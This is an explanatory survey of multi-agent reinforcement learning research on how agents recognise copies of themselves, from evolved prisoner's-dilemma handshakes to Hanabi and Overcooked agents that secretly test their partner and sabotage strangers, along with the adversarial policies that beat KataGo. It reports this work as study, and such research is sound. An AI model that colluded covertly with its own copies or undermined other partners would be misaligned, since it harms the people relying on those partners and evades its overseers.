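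The experimenters then used IMPALA, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train agents with recurrent memory. An agent that trained only against another learner of the same type averaged 16 points against the 43 programs, while one that trained against the programs themselves averaged 220. When ten programs were held back from training, the agent averaged only 120 to 130 points against those ten, which means that much of what it had learned was specific to the opponents in its pool.

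To improve this, they also trained the agent to name its opponent. An extra output guessed the program's identity, and its mistakes were used to adjust the same network that chose the moves. With the strongest setting, this added 11 to 16 points per match against the held-back programs at four stages of training. Learning to tell the familiar programs apart evidently helped the agent read unfamiliar ones too.

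The final version, PopRL, trains two such agents together. In each game, an agent plays its fellow learner with a set probability and otherwise plays a randomly chosen program. Games against the fellow learner are meant to expose weaknesses that games against the programs might not. The naming task has 44 possible answers, one for each program and one for the fellow learner.

| Player | Average score against the programs | Largest average loss to any program | Difference |
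|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder (winner of the first competition) | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| IMPALA, fellow learner only | 16.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

PopRL had a high score and low exploitability, but it ranked just below two hand-written programs that were more than 20 years older.

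The 44th answer comes close to a label for the agent itself, but it refers to a fellow learner that has its own weights and learns from its own games. The agent could learn to give this answer from the fellow learner's habits without connecting them to its own. Lanctot and colleagues report PopRL's scores, but not how often it identified the fellow learner correctly. PopRL is therefore evidence that identifying opponents can improve play, but not that an agent recognises itself. A useful follow-up would replace the fellow learner with an exact copy of the agent, then with an unfamiliar agent of similar style, and compare the agent's answers.

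Chinchilla did well without identifying its opponent and with no training on the game. It predicted the opponent's next move from a list of past moves and played the move that would beat it. An agent can therefore exploit an opponent by continuing a pattern, even if it can't identify who is producing it.

The benchmark also shows that using more memory can make a player easier to exploit. One learning rule adjusts its move probabilities during the match and can keep separate records for different recent histories. With a single record, it averaged 67 points against the programs, and its largest average loss to any one of them was 35. With a separate record for each possible previous round, its average rose to 178 and its largest loss to 91. With a record for each possible pair of previous rounds, its average stayed about the same at 171, but its largest loss rose to 155. A player that reacts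 to its opponent's habits becomes predictable itself, and some of the programs could exploit that.

### Predicting others with one's own policy

The naming task treats each opponent as a separate category. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) instead assumed that the other player is like the agent itself. In their games, each player has a goal that the other can't see. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, infers that goal.

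1. The agent chooses its move with a network that takes in the state of the game, its own goal and its current guess at the other player's goal.
2. When the other player moves, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped, and checks how likely the network was to make that move.
3. It changes its guess so that the observed move becomes more likely, and uses the new guess when it next chooses a move. The network's weights stay the same throughout the game.

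Raileanu and colleagues tested this in three small grid games. In the coin game, two players share a reward for collecting coins of either player's assigned colour and lose points for the third colour. In the recipe game, they compete for scarce ingredients. In the door game, one player has to stand on a switch to open the other's door.

Across the three games, the agent settled on the correct goal in about 60 to 80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of its correct inferences came within the first five steps, while inference took longer in the door game. In the recipe game, agents that used the method won about 75 to 80% of their games against agents that didn't infer goals. An agent given the opponent's true goal did much better than those that had to infer it.

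The designers of the door game drew its two players from a pool of five agents, each with its own policy. They left the players' identities out of the input so that the agents couldn't use them to divide the two roles. Each agent still used its own policy to predict every partner it met.

In Self Other-Modeling, the agent assumes that the other player is similar to itself, a shortcut that is also available in self-play. It never checks whether the other player is a copy. The designers built in the assumption of similarity and named relaxing it as future work. The agent infers the other player's goal, so the results don't show that it can recognise itself or identify a particular opponent.

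The grid-game results suggest a limit on how well varied instructions, such as AlphaStar's assigned strategies, can hide a copy. An agent that can work out which goal would make it play the way its opponent does might recognise a copy of itself despite their different instructions. However, the grid games had only a few possible goals, and a StarCraft agent would have to search through far more.

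### Handshakes, designed and evolved

An observer who waits for differences in style may need a long time to identify a copy, but copies that use an agreed signal can recognise each other much faster.

The University of Southampton (2004) announced in October that a team of its computer scientists had won a new edition of a well-known tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their programs recognised one another by a set sequence of opening moves, called a handshake. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain how it worked in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*.

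In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Every team member opens with a fixed code of cooperations and defections. Ordinary members then defect for the rest of the match unless the opponent has played one of the team's codes. They cooperate with one another and with a designated leader, which has its own code and defects against them to collect 5 points a round. Against a stranger, the leader cooperates for two moves and then plays tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's previous move. The tournament also pairs each program with a copy of itself, and the leader cooperates with its copy.

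A longer code is harder for a stranger to match by accident. With two codes of L moves each, a stranger playing at random avoids both with probability 1 − 2/2^L. But the tournament had noise, which sometimes changed a player's move. If noise changes each move with probability γ, two team members both play their codes correctly with probability (1 − γ)^(2L), which falls as L grows. The team therefore used error-correcting codes, which can be read correctly even if noise changes a few moves. The table assumes that noise changes one move in ten.

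| Code | Opening moves | Chance of telling a stranger from a team member | Chance that team members recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 moves | 3 | 75% | 53% |
| Plain, 7 moves | 7 | 98% | 23% |
| Corrects up to three errors | 15 | 94% | 89% |

A handshake provides far more evidence per move than ordinary play. A stranger playing at random matches each move of a given code half the time, so each correct move adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of evidence that the opponent is a copy. Without noise, seven correct moves raise the odds of a copy from even to more than 99 to 1. Ordinary play at a D of 0.1 would take about 46 moves. If the copy were one opponent in 900, a handshake would still need only about 17 moves, so a larger pool does little to slow recognition.

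In the 2004 tournament, the researchers entered four teams of 28 programs. The winning leader scored 13% more than the best program from outside their teams. In 2005, they entered one team of 20 with the stronger code and won the noisy event by 5%.

The programs recognised teammates by a code, so a rival that learned it could have passed as a team member. To guard against this, members kept checking that a supposed teammate behaved as expected. The handshake let copies recognise each other, but people designed every part of it.

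Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found that handshakes can also develop without anyone designing them. They simulated fixed-size populations in which every player played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against all the others. Players with higher total scores were more likely to produce a copy of themselves, which replaced a player picked at random. This continued until all players used the same strategy.

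Knight and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies programs at random and keeps the best, to train three strategies to take over such populations. In each simulation, half the players used the strategy in training and the other half used one of 150 opposing strategies. Two of the trained strategies, TF1 and TF2, developed handshakes.

TF1 is a finite state machine with 16 states. Its current state and the opponent's latest move determine its next move and next state. Against a copy of itself, it goes through three stages.

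1. It cooperates in the first two rounds.
2. It defects in the third round, and so does its copy.
3. The copy's defection moves it into a state where it cooperates for as long as the other player does.

If the other player cooperates in the third round instead of returning TF1's signal, which is to defect, TF1 doesn't enter that state. Its published rules imply that it punishes a player that always cooperates by defecting in half of all rounds. It repeats the signal every six rounds, so a player that cooperated for eight rounds and defected in the ninth would still get it to cooperate.

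Neither handshake is perfectly selective. TF2 also cooperates with two other strategies that have similar openings, and one program of another type gets TF1 to cooperate after about 20 rounds. But both treat their copies differently from nearly all other strategies. In this behavioural sense they recognise themselves, and they learned to do so in training even though it was not an objective.

They don't pass the stricter test of representing the opponent as a copy, because they can't predict how it would play after a change to their own rules. Suppose a programmer changes only TF1's first move, to defection. Under the remaining rules, two of the modified copies would fail to recognise each other and would defect in every round from the third onward. The expected signal is fixed in TF1's rules, and TF1 can't work it out from its own behaviour.

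Knight and colleagues then compared 164 strategies as invaders and as defenders. An invader starts with one player and is tested on whether it takes over the population. A defender starts with all the players but one. These are the ranks in populations of 14.

| Strategy | Handshake | Rank as invader | Rank as defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | Designed by people | 23 | 1 |
| TF1 | Evolved | 46 | 2 |
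| TF2 | Evolved | 30 | 3 |
| TF3 | None | 16 | 13 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | None | 1 | Below 16 |

A handshake works best when copies are common. A lone invader has no copies to recognise, and its early defection can provoke lasting retaliation. In a population of 14, a defender facing one invader has copies as 12 of its 13 opponents. TF1 trained in populations of 12, where five of its 11 opponents were copies at the start of each simulation. This 45% share is somewhat higher than the share of self-play in AlphaStar's league.

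TF1 and TF2 developed self-recognition even though they trained with 150 different opposing strategies, which is evidence against the idea that a varied pool prevents it. The variety may have helped, because a signal that distinguishes copies from other opponents is useful only if there are other opponents. But the prisoner's dilemma rewards copies for cooperating, so these results don't show that the same would happen in a zero-sum league.

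Knight and colleagues had earlier trained strategies to earn high scores in tournaments, and those strategies did not develop handshakes. The researchers concluded that the training objective made the difference. But the earlier strategies trained against other strategies, while TF1 and TF2 trained in populations in which half the members were copies of themselves, so the copies could explain part of the effect. TF3 had the same objective as TF1 and TF2 but did not develop a handshake. It trained with fewer states, a smaller population and some noise, and any of these could have been responsible.

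An agent with sixteen states has only four bits of memory, which can be enough to recognise a copy by a handshake. Players can learn more about their opponents from longer histories. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, showed that a player can use the history of play to label its opponents by strategy and work out how common each type is. In their prisoner's dilemma populations, players that behaved alike formed cooperative coalitions and eventually defected against everyone else.

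Letting an agent remember only the previous round would rule out multi-move handshakes such as TF1's, but it would also weaken the agent. In Knight and colleagues' populations of more than three players, none of the top five strategies relied on the previous round alone. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) likewise found that memory-one strategies suffer from their short memory against several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memories can outperform them.

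## 2020 to 2025: cooperative agents that test for their own copy, and training that stops them

TF1 and TF2 evolved their handshakes in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain by defecting. In a fully cooperative game the players share one score, so neither gains by working against the other. Yet neural networks trained by self-play for such games often depend on playing with their own copies, and in 2023 researchers found some networks that tested whether their partner was a copy.

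### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which each player sees the partner's hand but not their own. The players work together to stack cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a shared token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends early after three misplayed cards.

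Partners can give a hint a private meaning as well as its literal one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-play agent that hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. A separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. The researchers trained 12 agents by self-play and paired them in every combination. Agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with the other agents, a loss of 89%, compared with 72% in the worst case of joint policy correlation in laser tag.

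Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. In a cooperative game, two equilibria can be incompatible, like driving on the left and driving on the right. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found an example in Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs make and deliver onion soup. One self-play agent had learned to circle the kitchen clockwise and another counterclockwise, and the two struggled to work together.

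### Removing the conventions

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, other-play, with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't know which, so two separately trained agents average about 0.11 points. The tenth lever is a better choice because it is the only one that stands out.

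In other-play, the learner still plays only with a copy of itself, but the algorithm disguises the copy by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable in the game. It maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ, where J is the team's expected score and π is the learner's policy. Hanabi's five colours, for example, can be relabelled in 120 ways. If the copy sees blue where the learner sees red, the two can't share a secret meaning for blue.

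Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training task, predicting whether a card is playable, raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents together, but those agents did not play well with partners they had not trained with. One likely reason is that agents that train together can develop a private convention.

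Relabelling doesn't remove every private convention. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that survives any swap of colours. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that also removes conventions of this kind. The learner assumes that a fixed policy, at first a random one, made all past moves and that its own current policy will make all future ones. A random player's hint carries only its literal meaning, so the learner can't read anything more into it.

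Training this way requires a belief model, a network that predicts the hidden cards as if the fixed policy had made the earlier moves. At each turn, the algorithm draws a set of hidden cards from this model, simulates the next moves with those cards and trains the learner on the result.

In a small test game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Self-play agents used the bulb, but "on" meant dog in some training runs and cat in others, so pairs from different runs scored +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner.

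The trained policy can then serve as the fixed policy for another level of training, which brings conventions back in a predictable order. Clone Bot, in the last column, imitates human players.

| Training method | With own copy | With a separately trained agent | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
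| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used different network designs, so their row is only roughly comparable. The other rows show that an agent can give up its private conventions and still score about as well with a copy of itself.

### Agents that sabotage strangers

To test how well an agent plays with strangers, researchers need partners with different conventions. One way to get them is to reward a new agent for scoring high with its own copy and low with an existing agent. But the new agent can earn that reward without changing its convention much if it checks whether its partner is its own copy and loses on purpose with any other partner.

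Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate this with a plate in Overcooked.

1. One chef puts a plate down in an odd place.
2. If the other chef is its copy, it picks the plate up. A different agent keeps fetching onions.
3. If the plate has moved, the first chef cooks as usual. If not, it sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing from then on.

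The plate is a handshake. It costs two copies almost nothing, so training for a high self-play score does little to discourage it.

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), Cui, Lupu and colleagues measured this kind of sabotage. They started with four existing agents: Rank Bot, which favours number hints; Color Bot, which favours colour hints; Clone Bot; and an off-belief agent. For each one, they trained three new agents, which they called self-play worst responses. Each new agent played 75% of its games with its own copy and 25% with the existing agent. The algorithm reversed the sign of the reward in games with the existing agent.

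They counted a sabotage whenever an agent played a card that it could tell was unplayable from the information already revealed.

| Existing agent | New agent's score with own copy | Score with existing agent | Sabotages per game with existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86 | 0.00 | 2.36 |
| Color Bot | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Clone Bot | 23.90 | 0.00 | 2.17 |
| Off-belief agent | 23.82 | 0.00 | 2.04 |

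An ordinary off-belief agent makes about 0.06 such plays per game with its own copy. The figure for Color Bot is lower because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. The agents trained against Color Bot instead played cards they had no hints about, which the strict count leaves out.

The new agents also sabotaged games with existing agents they had never trained with, 1.57 times per game on average. They had evidently learned to sabotage partners other than themselves, not just the one partner that training punished them for helping. But their check for their own copy was imperfect, and in one set of pairings two of the new agents scored about 10 points with Rank Bot, which neither had trained with.

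This is strong evidence that a neural network can learn to behave differently with its copy than with almost anyone else. It doesn't show that the network represents its partner as itself, because a fixed test of the partner's moves would be enough to produce the same behaviour, as it was for TF1.

The training mixture was close to OpenAI Five's, but the reversed reward made recognition much more valuable. Suppose an agent can't tell its partners apart, and scores 24 with its copy and 12 with the existing agent. It would average 0.75 × 24 − 0.25 × 12 = 15 points per game. If it could recognise the existing agent and sabotage every game with it to score 0, it would average 18. A zero-sum league never reverses the reward according to who the opponent is, so its agents lack this incentive.

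### Redrawing the partner at every turn

Cui and colleagues prevent the sabotage with ADVERSITY, a method based on off-belief learning. It goes through these steps at every turn of a training game.

1. The agent chooses a move from what it has observed so far.
2. The algorithm draws a partner for this turn only. With probability λ the partner is the existing agent, and otherwise it is the agent's own copy.
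3. A belief model draws hidden cards that fit the history. If the partner is the existing agent, the model assumes that this agent's policy made all the earlier moves. If it is the copy, the model assumes that they came from the previous level of training, or from a random player at the first level.
4. In a simulated game with those cards, the agent makes its move and the drawn partner replies.
5. The agent trains on the outcome, and the real game continues to the next turn.

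The training target in step 5 is

w · (r₁ + γr₂) + γ²V

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the two simulated moves, γ is a discount on later rewards and V is the estimated value of the rest of the game. The weight w is +1 if the partner is the copy and −1 if it is the existing agent.

The draw of the next partner doesn't depend on anything that has happened in the game, so a handshake can't help the agent predict it. In the earlier calculations, each observed move shifted the odds that the opponent was the copy. Here, with λ = 0.25, the chance that the next partner is the copy is always 75%, so an agent that sabotaged the game would hurt itself three times out of four. The agent may still be able to spot familiar habits in the history, but they no longer indicate when sabotage would benefit it.

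Cui and colleagues trained seven levels, setting λ to 0.25 at the first and lowering it by 0.08 at each level until it reached zero, so the last three levels were ordinary off-belief learning. The new conventions persisted because the agent at each level interpreted hints by the conventions of the level before.

| Existing agent | New agent's score with own copy | Score with existing agent | Score with a separately trained version | Sabotages per game with existing agent |
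|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief agent | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

Sabotage fell to about the rate of ordinary mistakes, with no loss of skill. The low scores with the existing agents now come mostly from different conventions. For example, an agent trained to differ from Rank Bot used colour hints and scored almost 20 points with Color Bot, although the two had never trained together.

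The results were less consistent for the off-belief agent. Its three new agents scored 1.67, 20.00 and 5.53 with it, so the second had hardly become incompatible.

### Switching to self-play without notice

ADVERSITY relies on hidden information. In Hanabi, the same history can fit many different hands, so the algorithm can always find a hand that makes the history plausible for the drawn partner. In Overcooked, both players see the whole kitchen. If the plate is still where the first chef left it, no hidden fact could make the game look like one between two copies. Sarkar and colleagues therefore designed CoMeDi, a method that changes the course of the game itself. Its key component is mixed-play.

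1. The algorithm picks a random moment in the game.
2. Until then, it chooses each player's policy afresh at every step, either the one in training or an earlier one. It discards the rewards from this phase.
3. From that moment on, both players use the policy in training, and the rewards count. The agents get no signal that the switch has happened.

The agent can no longer infer from an unmoved plate that its partner is a stranger. The plate can also be unmoved in mixed-play, where the partner is now a copy and sabotage lowers the agent's own reward.

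CoMeDi trains one new convention at a time, minimising

−J(π, π) + α · J(π, π\*) − β · M(π, π\*)

where π is the new policy, π\* is the earlier policy it works best with, J is the expected score of a pair and M is the expected score in mixed-play. The weights α and β set how strongly the method penalises compatibility with π\* and rewards good play after the switch.

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces. In each of two rounds, both must move one or two spaces at the same time, and they earn a point if they land on the same space, so a perfect score is 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so an agent that steps off is clearly not trying to win.

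| β | Score with own copy | Score with earlier agent | Games with earlier agent in which a player steps off | Perfect games with earlier agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the agents also did worse with their own copies, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to the handshake. When β was too high, the new agent started copying the old convention.

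For Overcooked, the researchers used CoMeDi to train eight conventions, then trained one agent to imitate all eight. Twenty-five people then played with this agent and three other agents in two kitchens.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| Trained on policies that differ in their moves | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
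| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because those agents differed only in mixed-play. In Coordination Ring, where players easily get in each other's way, mixed-play raised the score by almost half. CoMeDi also scored above the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, but that average comes from a separate group of only eight people.

A known weakness of mixed-play is that it assumes repeating a handshake lowers the agents' reward. If they had a signal that didn't, like Alice's light bulb, they could repeat it at every step and recognise each other again after the switch. ADVERSITY should be less vulnerable to this, since the agent commits to its move before the algorithm draws the partner.

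### Why drawing once per game is different

Cui and colleagues' worst-response agents kept the same partner for a whole game, so they could use its early moves to predict its later ones. Agents in AlphaStar's league also face the same opponent for a whole game, and a larger pool doesn't stop an agent from making this kind of prediction.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains an agent with a pool of partners, some of which stick to one convention while others can follow several. The agent treats its partner's identity as hidden and infers it from play. It learns to test which conventions its partner knows and then steer the pair towards the best one. Sriraman and colleagues note that an all-round agent can score lower than one specialised for a single partner, because working out who the partner is takes time.

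Redrawing the partner at every turn requires a belief model for each policy the algorithm might draw and a simulator that can continue from an imagined position. The players must also take turns and see each other's moves. Cui and colleagues name the large amount of computation it needs as the method's main limitation.

Nobody in this line of work tested redrawing in a competitive game, so whether it would carry over can only be inferred. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues suggest extending the method to two-player zero-sum games as future work. They also point out that simultaneous moves can be converted into turns by hiding the first player's move until the second has chosen. Poker looks like a good candidate because players bet in turn and only the cards are hidden. StarCraft looks much harder because most of the opponent's actions happen out of sight.

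Redrawing the opponent during a hand would cause problems even in poker. In the earlier example of a bold and a cautious player, an opponent who has already raised folds to a second raise about 91% of the time. If the algorithm redrew the opponent after the first raise, ignoring what that raise revealed, the figure would be 50%. A learner trained that way would underestimate how often real opponents fold, and so would bluff too rarely against them.

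More generally, a learner that can't use its opponent's identity loses what it could have gained by adapting to that opponent, so redrawing opponents would harm performance least in a pool of players that are hard to exploit.

Mixed-play would be easier to adapt, because it needs neither a belief model nor hidden information. A league could begin some games with moves from several policies and then have the learner play against its copy. The learner could no longer conclude from an unfamiliar opening that its opponent wasn't a copy, but it could still identify the opponent from later moves.

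### Cooperating with a near-copy

How much it matters whether an agent recognises its copy depends on what the agent would then do differently. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the players have no earlier moves to learn from. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

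Each agent has a threshold, and the difference between two agents is the gap between their thresholds. Before choosing, each agent receives this difference plus random noise between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if the total is at or below its own threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the difference is 0.25, so the first agent cooperates 25% of the time and the second 50%.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate, and neither player can gain by changing its own threshold. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount d. The gap grows to d, so its opponent cooperates with probability 1 − d, while the player itself cooperates with probability 1 − 2d. The opponent's cooperation is worth 3 points to the player and its own defection is worth 1, so it averages

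3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d

which is less than the 3 points it had before. A player that tries to exploit its near-copy becomes less similar to it, and loses more from the opponent's response than it gains by defecting.

Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks on a more complex version, in which mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. When randomly initialised networks took turns learning best responses to each other, they generally ended up defecting. In a second experiment, each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random policies. After this preparation, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average score over all runs was about −2.8. The networks still lost some of their initial cooperation as they trained against each other.

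The experimenters gave these agents a measure of similarity, so the experiments didn't test whether agents could work it out from play. The results suggest that hiding the exact copy in a pool may not be enough to prevent this kind of cooperation, because a pool of recent ancestors contains many near-copies. In the simple version, an agent with a threshold of 1 would cooperate 90% of the time with an earlier snapshot whose threshold was 0.9.

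### One partner in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues varied the task from game to game instead of the partner, the opposite of what an opponent pool does. In their method, cross-environment cooperation, the learner plays only with its own copy. For Overcooked, they wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens.

They compared this with two methods that vary the partner in a single kitchen. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a pool of self-play agents saved at different stages of training. E3T is a form of self-play that makes the partner's moves partly random and trains a network to predict what partners will do. Every method trained for 3 billion steps.

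Jha and colleagues tested the agents with separately trained partners in the five standard kitchens, which they had kept out of the cross-environment training. The cross-environment agents scored highest on average, even though the other agents had trained in the kitchens where they were tested. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained with fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero.

A smaller test used a game in which two agents must reach different target squares and each sees only its immediate surroundings. Cross-environment agents scored 0.74 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.61 for agents trained with a pool and 0.03 for agents trained by ordinary self-play.

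The results with people were more mixed. In a study with 80 participants in two kitchens, cross-environment agents did better than those trained with fictitious co-play but worse than E3T. Participants still rated the cross-environment agents more highly as partners, and these agents bumped into people less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to get out of the way, which can lose points when the human plays poorly.

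Varying the partner as well as the kitchen didn't help with the same amount of training. Adding E3T's partly random partner lowered the score in the standard kitchens from about 131 to 28. Training was still slower after 2 billion steps, so a longer run or a larger network might have narrowed the gap.

A cross-environment learner trains only with its own copy, yet it becomes better at playing with strangers. This is probably because a routine the copies develop together for one kitchen is useless in the next, so the agent has to rely on the positions of the onions, pots and plates. An agent can therefore stop depending on its copy's habits even if nothing hides the copy from it. Jha and colleagues didn't test whether their agents could still tell a copy from a stranger.

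## 2022 to 2026: whether varied opponents protect against strategies nobody trained on

An agent that doesn't rely on its copy's habits can still have weaknesses that none of its training partners exploits. Researchers can look for them by freezing the finished agent and training a new opponent, called an attacker, solely to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues proposed using such attackers to measure exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2020). The result is a lower bound, since a better attacker might win by more. In small games their estimates approached the exact values, and in larger ones their attackers learned to exploit even an AlphaZero agent.

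### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, it plays much better than the best humans.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers from random weights. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

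1. The attacker played a frozen version of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate KataGo.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later snapshot. The second attacker went on to face the strongest snapshot with more and more search.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

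They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. These are the results against the unpatched program.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
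|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. More search lowers it, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

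### Why self-play had not exposed the weakness

When two copies of an agent both wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so their games don't correct the mistake. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration in this way, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

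Adding older snapshots would probably not have helped. The ring attack also worked well against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, so later snapshots probably had the same weakness.

Adding separately trained Go programs to a pool might not have helped either. People have used ring attacks to beat several of them, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so they apparently make the same mistake despite their different playing styles.

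When KataGo looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose the opponent's moves, so it assumes every opponent plays like KataGo. This assumption is accurate in self-play and doesn't require the program to recognise its opponent. But it probably doesn't explain the losses, because KataGo misjudges the ring itself, and knowing that its opponent wasn't a copy would not have corrected that.

### Attackers and league exploiters

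Like a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league, the KataGo attacker trains to beat one kind of opponent and can practise against earlier versions of it when the current one is too strong.

| | AlphaStar's main exploiter | KataGo's ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Main agents that are still learning | A frozen program |
| Starting point | A network that imitates humans | Random weights |
| Training before it restarts or stops | At most about 2% of a main agent's training steps | About 14% of KataGo's training computation |
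| Use of its discoveries | A frozen copy joins the pool | None, unless developers add them to training |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, since the games and training methods differ. They suggest that an exploiter on AlphaStar's schedule might find a weakness that takes as little training to discover as the early pass, but could restart before finding one like the ring. A frozen opponent is also easier to study, because it can't correct a weakness while the attacker is learning to exploit it.

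### Training against the attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on ring attacks by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where one was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions, and two other defences. One defence put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. An attacker then trained against the improved program. KataGo's training data kept games from all earlier rounds, so it continued to train on strategies the attackers had found, much as an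 agent does in a league.

The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that, unlike KataGo's, doesn't process the board mainly through small local patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that local processing might cause the weakness.

| Defended program | Attack | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Attacker's computation as a share of the defender's |
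|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The 467% figure for the vision transformer includes training the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

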